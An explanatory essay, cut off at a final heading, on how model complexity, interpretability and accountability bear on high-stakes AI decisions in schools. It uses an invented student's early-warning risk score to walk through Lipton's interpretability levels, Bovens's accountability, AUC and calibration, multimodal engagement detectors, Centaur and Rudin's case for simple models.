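# Model Complexity, Interpretability and Accountability in High-Stakes AI Decisions

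## What complexity, interpretability and accountability mean

Schools, courts, banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) models to predict or judge how people behave. In education, these models grade essays, estimate which students will drop out, and look for signs of cheating, boredom or distress. Older models use tables of school records, while newer ones may be multimodal, taking in more than one kind of data, such as text, video, audio and sensor readings. Some of the outputs inform decisions about final grades, admissions or discipline. Such decisions are called high-stakes because they substantially affect a person's opportunities, rights or safety. People expect institutions to answer for these decisions, but disagree about whether an institution can do so when nobody on its staff can follow the model's calculation. They disagree partly because writers use the words complexity,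 interpretability and accountability for different things.

### An example student

Leah, an invented student, is fourteen and about to start high school. Her district runs an early warning system, which scores students by their predicted risk of failing or dropping out. Leah's score for the risk of not graduating on time is 0.70, above the district's cut-off of 0.50, so her name goes on a list, and a counsellor moves her out of an advanced mathematics class and into a support period. Over half of US public schools had some version of an early warning system by 2015, according to a federal survey cited in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023).

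Leah would want to know which facts about her went into the score, whether they are correct, and what she could do to get the class back. Her teacher needs to know how far to trust this particular score and what sort of help would suit the problem behind it. A score alone may give little guidance. Wisconsin, for example, ran its system from 2012 to 2023 without prescriptive guidelines on how schools should act on the results, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The school needs to know, across many students, how often the system is wrong, whether its errors fall more heavily on some groups, and whether the support period helps the students placed in it. An appeal body, such as a panel of the school board, has to establish who decided what, under which rule and on what evidence, and then judge whether the decision should stand.

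The score itself also needs interpreting. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page, a score is the share of similar students in earlier years who graduated on time. Read the same way, Leah's 0.70 describes the group the system matched her to, and means that about 70 of every 100 earlier students with records like hers did not graduate on time. Wisconsin also gave each score a margin of error, and put a student in the high-risk category only if the whole range was on the risky side of the cut-off. Under that rule, a margin of 0.15 would leave Leah at high risk (0.55 to 0.85), while a margin of 0.25 would make her a moderate case (0.45 to 0.95). Schools in Wisconsin could choose a different cut-off, so a student's risk category also depended on a human decision.

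### Complexity and opacity

A model's complexity is the number of inputs, parameters and interactions it uses to reach an output. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Two inputs interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. For example, ten absences might raise the risk slightly for a student who has always attended one school, but sharply for a student who has just moved. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts a model's inputs, its interactions, and the inputs whose effect changes direction, as when risk falls with age and then rises. The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of inputs. Wisconsin's system used over 40 inputs, and 40 inputs can form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

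Researchers often treat complexity and lack of interpretability as the same thing, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) observes, and measure both by the number of rules in a model or the depth of a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction). This is a reasonable shortcut for comparing one tree with another, but it fails as a definition because people can be unaware of how even a very simple model works.

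A model is opaque to a person who receives its output but has no real sense of how or why the inputs led to it. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three causes of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or public body conceals how the model works to protect its trade or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people are not trained to read code and statistics. The third is the model's calculation, which involves so many quantities at once that it does not match the way people reason. This third kind of opacity remains even when an expert has all of the code and data.

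Each cause needs a different remedy. If the vendor of Leah's system refuses to release a ten-line formula, a court order or a contract clause would solve the problem. If the formula is public but the counsellor cannot read it, training or a competent adviser would be enough. Neither kind of remedy works if the score comes from a network with millions of parameters, because full disclosure would give the appeal panel only a file of numbers. The term "black box" covers any model whose calculation people cannot follow because it is too complex, secret, or both, so an argument about black boxes can easily shift from one cause to the other.

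### Levels of interpretability

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its own calculation from input to output, though it is unclear how much they must be able to follow. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the word had no agreed meaning and that researchers were calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. His categories of meaning are still used, for example to classify the models in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

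The strictest standard, which Lipton calls simulatability, requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Suppose Leah's district starts each student's score at 0.10 and adds 0.02 for each day absent last year, 0.05 for each day of suspension and 0.10 for each change of school. Leah missed 20 days, served 2 days of suspension and changed schools once, so her score is 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.70. Her parents can check this by hand. If they find that 12 of the absences belong to another student with the same surname, they can work out that the correct score is 0.46, which is below the cut-off.

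Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and step have a meaning a person can understand. Nobody has to hold the whole model in mind. Lipton also describes a kind of transparency that concerns the training procedure, such as whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution. This hardly matters to Leah, but it does matter to engineers who retrain a model every year.

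When a model meets none of these standards, people may still receive a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output produced after training by a separate method or by the model itself. It might be a sentence, a highlighted image, a list of the inputs that mattered most or a set of similar past cases. Lipton points out that human explanations are also post-hoc, since people may decide by one process and explain by another. He sees this as a reason both to accept such explanations and to be cautious about them. Admissions officers have cited virtues such as "leadership" for decisions that reflected racial or gender discrimination, and developers who tune a model's explanations to please their audience could, deliberately or not, produce similarly misleading ones.

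The terms are easy to confuse. In *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) explained Lipton's scheme to teachers but put "explainability" at the top, and they later added a correction. Lipton's top term is "interpretability", with transparency and post-hoc explanation beneath it.

Lipton rejects reading the levels as a ranking of model types, with linear models at the top and neural networks at the bottom. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, as the district's rule does. With 5,000 inputs, such as counts of every word in Leah's essays and every click in her learning software, the arithmetic would be no harder, but checking one score by hand would take about seven hours at five seconds a term. The reader would then have thousands of tiny additions and subtractions, not a short list of reasons.

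The individual weights may also mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Leah's 5,000 inputs would overlap far more than those do, so a weight that looks like a finding about one habit may mostly reflect which other inputs the model includes. If engineers first transform the inputs into quantities with no everyday meaning, the model also loses decomposability. Lipton concludes that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a large enough linear model, rule list or tree.

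A decision tree can have thousands of branches, yet any single student passes through only a handful of its questions. Leah could easily follow her own path, but the school has to know how the system treats every student, and the whole tree is far too big to read.

### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal penalties, and another body may impose them. For example, an ombudsman who can only publish a finding still counts as a forum if a parliament may act on it. But Bovens argues that if no consequences are possible, the actor is merely supplying information. Much of the literature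 on algorithms has since adopted this definition, which is narrower than the everyday use of the word as little more than praise for a well-run organisation.

In Leah's case, the actor is the school, or the district behind it, and the forum is the appeal panel. The model, which has no obligations and nothing to lose, is neither. Explanations can obscure this. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that when a system explains its decisions, people may come to see it as an agent that deserves the blame for them.

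An interpretable model helps the school meet part of its duty, because the panel can use the short formula to recompute the score and find the 12 mistaken absences. The school must also justify counting suspensions, which depend partly on how strict a school is, setting the threshold at 0.50, and responding to a high score by taking away a mathematics class when it might have offered a tutor. The formula contains no reasons for these choices, which people made and have to defend. The district's rules, not the model, determine whether the panel can question the counsellor and put Leah back in the class.

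So the two properties don't always occur together. A district could publish its formula but offer no appeal. It would then be transparent without being accountable, because transparency in Bovens's account does not guarantee scrutiny by any particular forum. Another district could use an unreadable network but let its panel order a fresh assessment by a teacher. That arrangement has most of what Bovens requires, though the panel would not get a good answer if it asked why Leah scored 0.70.

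Researchers disagree about how serious that gap is. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that proponents of Bovens's framework consider transparency and explainability necessary but not sufficient for accountability. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) uses "explanation" differently, to mean the evidence that a system's deployer owes to a forum. In that work, the evidence comes from staged tests of where performance drops and why. A school could produce such evidence without being able to trace how the system produced any single score.

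### Measuring how well a model predicts

Accuracy is a poor measure of a system that predicts rare outcomes, though a school defending its system will usually cite it. Kieser and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that predicts which of 1,000 students will fail a physics exam. It is right about 930 of them, an accuracy of 93%. But only 50 students fail, so predicting a pass for everyone would be 95% accurate. The system flags 80 students, of whom 30 fail (37.5%), and misses the other 20 who fail.

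Researchers therefore often report the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, a model might score five past students on their risk of dropping out. The two who dropped out scored 0.80 and 0.40, and the three who graduated scored 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The dropout has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a dropout and a graduate, all except 0.40 against 0.60, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

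At a cut-off of 0.50, the system flags one dropout and one graduate among the same five students and misses the other dropout, a much less impressive record than its AUC of 0.83 suggests. Halving every score would leave the order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the system would then flag nobody. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (Baker, Bosch and colleagues, 2024) defends the AUC against critics of its use in high-impact decisions, but accepts that it does not measure calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, and recommends reporting it with other measures. Calibration matters a good deal for Leah, because reading 0.70 as "70 in 100 similar students" depends on it.

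### The decisions at issue and the four views

Risk scoring is one of five uses of AI in schools that raise these problems. Automated grading assigns marks to essays and exams. Exam proctoring software monitors test-takers through a camera and flags behaviour that might be cheating. Engagement detection uses clicks, faces or posture to estimate whether a student is paying attention, and safety alerts flag messages or searches that may point to self-harm or violence. The stakes depend on how the output is used. They are low when an engagement estimate prompts a teacher to walk over to a student's desk, but higher when it counts towards a participation grade. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* that the people affected are typically minors and that the data record their behaviour in fine detail.

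There are four main views on what an institution should do:

- It should use simple models for high-stakes decisions, so that people can follow the actual calculation.
- It may use complex models where they predict better, provided that post-hoc explanations tell people what drove each output.
- It should use interpretable-by-design networks, neural networks whose structure makes part of their calculation readable, and so keep most of the predictive power without relying on explanations added later.
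- It should rest accountability on something other than interpretability, such as testing, records, human review and a working appeal.

The choice between a simple and a complex model depends largely on how much accuracy the simple one loses. Kieser and colleagues repeat the usual assumption that simple models generally predict poorly and complex ones better. If the difference is slight for records like Leah's, there is little reason to score her with a model that nobody can read. The case for post-hoc explanation also depends on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the calculation that produced the output. A report that attributes Leah's score to absences misleads her if the score really came from her neighbourhood. Even a faithful explanation might not help her teacher, who has to follow the score when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Only experiments with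 people can settle whether explanations help with that. The remaining disagreement is over whether the appeal panel can judge the school fairly without learning how the model produced the score of 0.70.

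## How models of human behaviour became more complex

The formula that scored Leah uses three facts from her school record to estimate whether she will graduate on time. Newer models have far more parameters and can use thousands of clicks, a wristband's readings or a video of her face. Many of them estimate a state of mind, such as attention, rather than an outcome the school will eventually record.

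### From school records to clickstreams

Logistic regression, a standard method for risk scores, is a linear model with an extra step that converts the total into a probability. With five inputs, it has six parameters (five weights and a starting value). It ignores the order and timing of events unless someone builds them into an input, so twenty absences spread over a year count the same as twenty in the last month.

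Learning software produces a different kind of record, called a clickstream, which lists every click, pause and answer with its time. A recurrent neural network takes in these events one by one and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it recalculates after each event:

new summary = f(W × old summary + U × latest event + b)

Training sets the numbers in W, U and b, while f is a fixed function that keeps the results within bounds. A final step turns the last summary into a score. If the summary has 100 numbers and each event has 20, then W has 10,000 numbers, U has 2,000 and b has 100, for a total of 12,100 parameters, not counting any in the final step.

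Such a network can use patterns that nobody thought to turn into an input, such as a student starting to skip hints after a run of wrong answers. But a click in September affects the December score only through thousands of recalculations, and the numbers in the summary don't have to correspond to anything a teacher could name. The model is no longer simulatable or decomposable in Lipton's sense, even though its only input is a list of clicks.

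### Fusing video, audio and sensor data

Cameras, microphones, eye trackers and wristbands add data in different formats. A multimodal model therefore usually has a separate network, called an encoder, to turn each kind of raw data into a list of numbers. *Bringing Multi-Modal Multi-Task Federated Foundation Models to Education Domain* (Borazjani, Khosravan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout of the largest such models. The encoders feed a shared "backbone", which relates the kinds of data to one another, and separate output layers then produce the answer for each task.

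Engineers can fuse the data at different points. In early fusion, they join the inputs, or simple measurements taken from them, into one list and train a single model on it. In late fusion, they train a separate model for each kind of data and combine only the models' predictions, for example by averaging them. Joint fusion is an intermediate approach in which each kind of data has its own encoder, the network merges the encoders' outputs, and training adjusts all the parts together to reduce the error of the final prediction.

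Suppose Leah's mathematics software uses late fusion to estimate whether she is disengaged. The software scores her face at 0.90, her voice at 0.30 and her clicks at 0.30, then averages the scores to get 0.50. A classmate who scores 0.50 on all three gets the same result. A teacher who sees only the average cannot tell that the camera alone raised Leah's score. However, the school could store the three scores and produce them at an appeal.

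Early and joint fusion produce no separate scores for each type of data that could be stored. The model might treat a quiet voice as a sign of disengagement only when the student's face is turned away. The effect then comes from the combination, and any way of dividing it between voice and face is a matter of convention. A network called MultiModN reduces this problem by adding one type of data at a time. Researchers have also tested whether people benefit from seeing the prediction from each data type separately.

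Training can also cause one kind of data to dominate a fused model. Each training step adjusts the parameters according to the remaining error. If the correct attention rating is 4 and the part of the network that handles faces already brings the prediction to 3.9, the part that handles heart rate is adjusted for an error of only 0.1. It may stay almost untrained, even if heart rate alone would have been informative. In early fusion, one kind of data can also dominate because it supplies far more numbers, as when a face supplies hundreds and a wristband supplies five. The school may then believe that its system weighs several sources of evidence, even though the other data can do little to correct the rating of a student whose face the camera reads badly.

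*Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) compared a model that used only faces, one that used only smartwatch data and one that fused the two. The data came from 57 people in ordinary classes, and each model estimated attention on a scale of 1 to 5 from the preceding ten seconds. The fused model had the lowest average error, 0.283 points, but its advantage over the face model was modest. The smartwatch may have added little information, or training may have neglected it, and comparing errors cannot show which. Experts provided the attention ratings, presumably judging by what they could see, which would favour the camera.

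The same researchers tried to narrow the differences in error between genders and age groups by penalising those differences during training. The gaps shrank on the data they used to tune the model, but not consistently for new students.

### Multimodal language models

A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Multimodal versions convert images and sound into the same kind of internal representation as words, so a researcher can show the model a video and ask about it in plain English. Both are foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

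*Human Behavior Atlas* (Ong, Dai and colleagues, 2025) collected 101,964 samples from 13 public datasets to adapt a general multimodal model to human behaviour. The samples include 35,046 videos and cover ten tasks, among them recognising emotion, sarcasm, intentions, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The researchers trained three versions of OmniSapiens-7B from a general model with about seven billion parameters. Two versions beat the general models used for comparison on eight of the ten tasks, and the third did so on seven. Training on the collection also helped with a task left out of that training. After brief extra training on sarcasm, OmniSapiens scored 0.658 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.473 for the general model it was built from.

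The results vary widely between tasks. The best version for each task answered 49% of the questions about people's intentions correctly, 30% of those about social situations and 16% of those about gestures and other non-verbal communication. On PTSD, two versions scored 1.00. A perfect score for a psychiatric condition is a reason to check whether the videos of people with PTSD differ from the others in some irrelevant way, such as where they were filmed.

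Ong and colleagues gave the model explicit measurements of facial landmarks, posture and tone of voice as well as the raw recordings. Its sarcasm score rose from 0.62 to 0.80, but its accuracy on intentions fell from 26% to 18%.

### Centaur and its critics

Centaur, the best-known foundation model of behaviour, works only with text and predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* how they built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They kept those parameters fixed and trained an added set 0.15% as large. The training data, Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, which the researchers transcribed into text by hand. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts.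 Others test memory or how people learn categories.

The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. At each step, the model received a person's history and assigned a probability to each possible next choice. On average, it gave the choice the person made a probability of about 64%. The figure was about 57% for existing cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of task, and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These percentages are converted from the paper's average log-likelihoods of −0.44, −0.56 and −0.58.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

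It also did well on experiments missing from its training data, including one with three slot machines and one on logical reasoning. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, later tested it on nine studies of how programmers understand code and found that it matched people's answers more closely than Llama did.

Many cognitive scientists accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it explains anything. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) write in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation", and report that simple changes to an experiment make the model behave in wildly implausible ways. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a real theory of the mind rules out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows memories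 of events to become easier to recall as time passes, yet Centaur could probably learn to reproduce data showing this. Its good fit to human data therefore reveals little about how people think. Orr and colleagues suggest using Centaur where errors would do little harm, which would exclude most decisions about students.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call inferring human-like thinking from human-like output an "ascription fallacy". They gave other language models a description of one well-known decision task, without training them on it, and found that these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. This weakens the case for attributing human thought processes to Centaur, though one task is weak evidence about the other experiments.

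Researchers disagree about how closely Centaur's behaviour resembles people's. Predicting a person's next choice from all their earlier ones is easier than generating a whole sequence of humanlike choices. Binz and colleagues tested the harder task by feeding Centaur's own choices back into it, and in one slot-machine task it earned an average of 54.12 points, close to the human average of 52.78. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined three tasks and found that the behaviour Centaur generated differed systematically from people's. A school that wanted to simulate how students would respond to a new policy would need a model that could generate humanlike behaviour, not just predict the next choice.

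Centaur's developers answer the complaint about explanation by using the model to improve simpler ones. In an example from their original paper, people choose between two products after seeing whether four experts approve of each one. The experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The researchers used a language model to generate a possible rule, which was that people pick the product with more approvals and use the best expert to break ties. They turned this rule into a formula and scored it with AIC, a statistic that rises with poor fit and with extra parameters, so lower is better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.

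They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed. In these, people had chosen a product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert endorsed it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting approvals and trusting the best expert, and the new formula scored 71.7, as good as Centaur. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the process by having a language model rewrite the formula. After five rounds, the average score was 80.72 and the best was 71.73.

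This result is useful to institutions as well as psychologists. A black box can show how much of people's behaviour is predictable, but if a readable formula predicts just as well, institutions gain no accuracy by using the black box. However, the task had only four pieces of information per product and fewer than 100 participants, so the result does not show that a formula could match a model that uses an hour of classroom video.

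### What an "engaged" label measures

Leah's risk score can be checked against whether she graduates on time. No comparable event shows whether she was engaged on a Tuesday afternoon. Leng, Eyal and colleagues (2026) note in *EduGage* that engagement has behavioural, emotional and cognitive sides that do not always match. A student can look attentive while daydreaming, or look blank while working through something difficult. Researchers therefore have to train and test their models on a substitute measure of engagement, which varies between studies.

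Leng and colleagues recorded the heart activity, skin conductance, brain signals, movement and gaze of sixteen college students as they watched instructional videos. At intervals, the students rated from 1 to 5 how hard it had been to pay attention during the previous minute. The best model's estimates of these ratings were off by 0.80 points on average. When the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, the model was right 71% of the time, but it scored only 63% on a measure that gives both categories equal weight. The researchers say that difficulty paying attention is neither engagement nor its opposite, because a student can be absorbed in demanding material and still find it hard to concentrate.

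In *Multimodal LLM-based approach for detecting Disengagement from Task Goal (DTG)*, Nasiar, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to detect something closer to visible behaviour. They studied 746 screen recordings of 180 students in grades 6 to 8 solving problems on a digital whiteboard. Two researchers marked a recording as disengaged if the student did anything unrelated to the problem before finishing it, such as drawing a smiley face or typing a joke. For the detector, the team gave plain English instructions to LLaVA-Video-7B, a small multimodal language model, without training it further. The model examined three frames from every ten seconds of video, and one suspicious clip was enough to flag the whole recording.

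With the best instructions, the model was right about 77.6% of the recordings it flagged, and it found 76.4% of the recordings that the researchers had marked. Its agreement with the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two human coders had reached 0.79 on a separate set of recordings. The paper does not make clear whether the model's figures come from the 546 recordings used to refine the instructions or the 200 held back for testing. If they come from the 546, they are probably somewhat too high.

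The detector flagged 79 recordings in all, so at the same error rate about 18 of those flags would be wrong. The mistakes were systematic. The model misread crossed-out work, unclear handwriting and tally marks as disengagement, so a student with messy handwriting would be at greater risk of a false flag. A more capable model might read handwriting better. The results also depended on the wording of the instructions. Changing "analyze" to "examine" lowered kappa from 0.71 to 0.65. An appeal panel could read the full instructions without learning why one verb worked better than the other.

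A school may misinterpret even a correct flag. Students whom the detector flagged more often tended to learn less between winter and spring, but the correlation was weak (−0.28) and not statistically significant after Nasiar and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The label shows that a student drew something irrelevant, but not whether the student was bored, stuck or finding the problem too easy, and a teacher would respond differently to each.

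The larger collections mix several kinds of label. In Human Behavior Atlas, some depression labels come from questionnaire scores, while some sarcasm samples are acted scenes from the sitcom *Friends*. Sang (2025) reports in *AI that thinks like us* that Be.FM, a behavioural model developed at the University of Michigan, Stanford and the company MobLab, can use age, gender and other demographic data to estimate whether someone is extroverted. Like Leah's risk score, such an estimate describes a group, so it would not belong in a student's file as an observation of that child.

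A label is valid if it measures what its name claims, whether or not people can read the model. For example, software might call a student engaged if she looks at the screen for at least 80% of a lesson. If Leah spends a third of the lesson working on paper, she can confirm that she scored 67% and still have a good case that the software is wrong about her. An unreadable network might predict a well-chosen label accurately. Interpretability can help people notice a bad label, since a rule about looking at screens is easy to question, but it cannot make the label valid. Labelling students this way also raises a legal question in the European Union, which bans most AI that infers emotions in schools.

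### Research prototypes and school systems

Schools do not use most of the models described here to make decisions. Borazjani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the use of multimodal, multi-task foundation models in education remained "largely aspirational". They blamed a shortage of suitable data, which schools and universities hold in separate systems and cannot pool because of privacy rules. Computing speed is less of an obstacle. The attention model that Fragkiadakis and colleagues tested took about a twentieth of a second per estimate on a powerful processor.

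The early warning systems that schools use, such as Wisconsin's, rely on tables of school records. Proctoring software and safety alerts already process video and messages, but results from research prototypes do not show how well those products work. The EduGage study took place in a laboratory with adult volunteers, and the disengagement detector processed recordings from the 2021–22 school year on a university server. Nasiar and colleagues judged its performance good enough for studying correlations across a group of students, which requires much less accuracy than making a decision about one student.

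## The case for simple models in high-stakes decisions

Some researchers argue that when the data are tables of school records, an institution has no good reason to use a model its staff cannot understand. The best-known statement of this view is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

### The argument against explaining black boxes

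Rudin objects to explanations produced by a second model built to imitate the black box. If the second model matched the black box's prediction for every student, the district could use it instead. But if it matches only 90% of the time, for example, it misdescribes the predictions for 100 of every 1,000 students, and someone reading an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

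Even if a model built to imitate another matches its every prediction, it may reach those predictions in a different way. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts and parole boards use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that the model relied on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a model could reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never took race as an input.

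This part of the argument applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "with 12 fewer absences, Leah would have scored below the cut-off", can be exactly true without describing how the system treats anyone else. The case for simple models therefore depends mostly on a second claim, that a simple model usually predicts about as well as a black box when the data are structured records with meaningful inputs. If so, the black box gives the district no benefit that could make up for its drawbacks.

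Rudin's main example is also COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in the data, though they look simple enough for a person to have written.

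A shorter list of inputs also leaves less room for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, a form with 130 entries will contain at least one error 73% of the time, compared with 5% for a form with five entries. In a talk, Rudin (2021) cites Glenn Rodriguez, who was refused parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. However, COMPAS is a black box because its vendor keeps it secret, and its documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if the company published it. The Rodriguez case therefore supports disclosure and shorter forms at least as strongly as it supports simple models.

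Being able to read a model can also help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team made larger gains by reading the models to find and correct problems in the data. A school analyst who saw predicted risk falling as absences rose would also know to check the attendance file.

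### Scoring systems and sparse trees

A scoring system is a linear model with a few inputs and small whole-number weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives one that a nurse can use without a computer to decide who should have a test for sleep apnea. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if it is at least 40, and −6 for being female. Anyone who scores above 1 goes for the test. A 62-year-old man with normal blood pressure and a body mass index of 25 scores 4, and a woman with the same details scores −2.

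Experts have written scoring systems by hand since the 1920s. Newer methods have a computer search for the one that minimises

average error on past cases + λ × number of inputs used

The penalty λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a shorter formula. If the error is the share of cases the model gets wrong and λ is 0.01, an extra input stays only if it lowers that share by at least one percentage point. Restricting the weights to whole numbers makes the best formula hard to find. Fitting ordinary weights and then rounding them can turn weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30 and so on into 5, 6 and a row of zeros, which drops inputs that may have mattered a good deal in combination.

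Sparse decision trees come from a similar search, with a penalty on the number of end points instead of inputs. CART, the standard algorithm of the 1980s, builds a tree from the top down, choosing the question that looks best at each step and never revising earlier choices. On one standard dataset that Rudin and colleagues use as an illustration, CART produced a tree with 16 end points that classified about 69% of new cases correctly. A newer algorithm that searches for the best tree as a whole produced one with nine end points that classified about 73% correctly. Someone who had tested only CART might have blamed the lower accuracy on decision trees in general.

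### Additive models and Leah's score

A linear model has to add the same amount of risk for the thirtieth absence as for the first. A generalized additive model replaces each fixed weight with a curve, so that risk can rise slowly at first, then steeply, then level off:

log-odds = baseline + f₁(absences) + f₂(failed courses) + …

The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) converts any total to a probability.

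Suppose Leah's district replaces its old formula with a model of this kind, and suppose she failed one course last year. Her file still shows 20 absences, 12 of which belong to the other student with her surname.

| | As recorded | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Absences | +1.2 (20 days) | +0.3 (8 days) |
| One failed course | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Total log-odds | 0.6 | −0.3 |
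| Probability of not graduating on time | 0.65 | 0.43 |

The first column gives Leah's parents two things to check, the absences and the failed course. When they find the mistake, they read the value for 8 days off the district's published curve and redo the sum. The corrected probability is below the cut-off of 0.50. They can also work out how large an error must be to change the result, since Leah's probability falls below the cut-off once absences contribute less than 0.6.

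A district with a black box could rerun it with 8 absences and get an equally exact score. But someone would first have to suspect that the attendance record was wrong, and the family would depend on the district or its vendor for the new score. With the additive model, the family can see how much the absences matter and recalculate the score themselves.

Leah can't learn from the table what would happen if she changed her behaviour, because a model can be fully readable and still describe only correlations. Removing 12 false absences corrects the score, but attending 12 more days next year might not improve her chances by the same amount. The illness or trouble at home that kept her away could be the real cause.

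Explainable boosting machines are additive models that build each input's curve from many small trees. Training starts from the baseline, fits a small tree that uses only absences, and adds a fraction of that tree's correction to the score. It then does the same for failed courses, using the remaining error, and cycles through the inputs many times. Because each tree uses a single input, the absence trees add up to one curve, which the district can print as a chart. The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but a reader needs only one chart for each input. In comparisons that Rudin and colleagues cite, boosting small groups of trees in this way generally predicted better than other methods of fitting the curves.

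A purely additive model cannot represent interactions, such as absences mattering more for a student who has just changed schools. Designers can add a chart for that pair of inputs, with absences on one axis and school changes on the other. People can read a few such charts, but not one for every pair of inputs.

### The Rashomon set

Examples alone cannot show that a simple model as accurate as a complex one usually exists. A more general argument starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

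Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give the idea a formal definition. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L̂(f) be the average error of model f on the training data. If f̂ is the model with the lowest error, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

where θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best tree is wrong about 28% of past students and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree in the class that is wrong about 29% or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models in the class that belong to the set.

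The argument is that a large set of good models has room for simple ones. As a rough illustration, if 1% of the models in a class are good and someone picks 500 at random, the chance of missing every good one is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Simple models are not a random sample, so the main theorem relies on other assumptions. One is that the error is smooth, meaning that a small change in a model's predictions can change its error only slightly. Another is that every good complex model has a simple one whose predictions differ from its own by no more than a small distance δ. The set must also be large enough to hold several non-overlapping "balls", each made up of all the models within δ of a central one. Each ball then contains a simple model, so a set with room for 20 balls contains at least 20 different simple models. The theorem also limits how far these models' error on new data can differ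 from their training error.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a simple model lies close to every good complex one. Together with smoothness, this assumption already guarantees a simple model that is only slightly worse than the best, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute. The assumption is plausible when a shallow tree can approximate a deep one, but a district cannot easily check whether it holds for its own records. Semenova and colleagues accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, and suggest comparing very different algorithms instead. If several reach about the same accuracy, the set of good models may well be large, and a simple model is worth looking for.

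### Why noise might favour simple models

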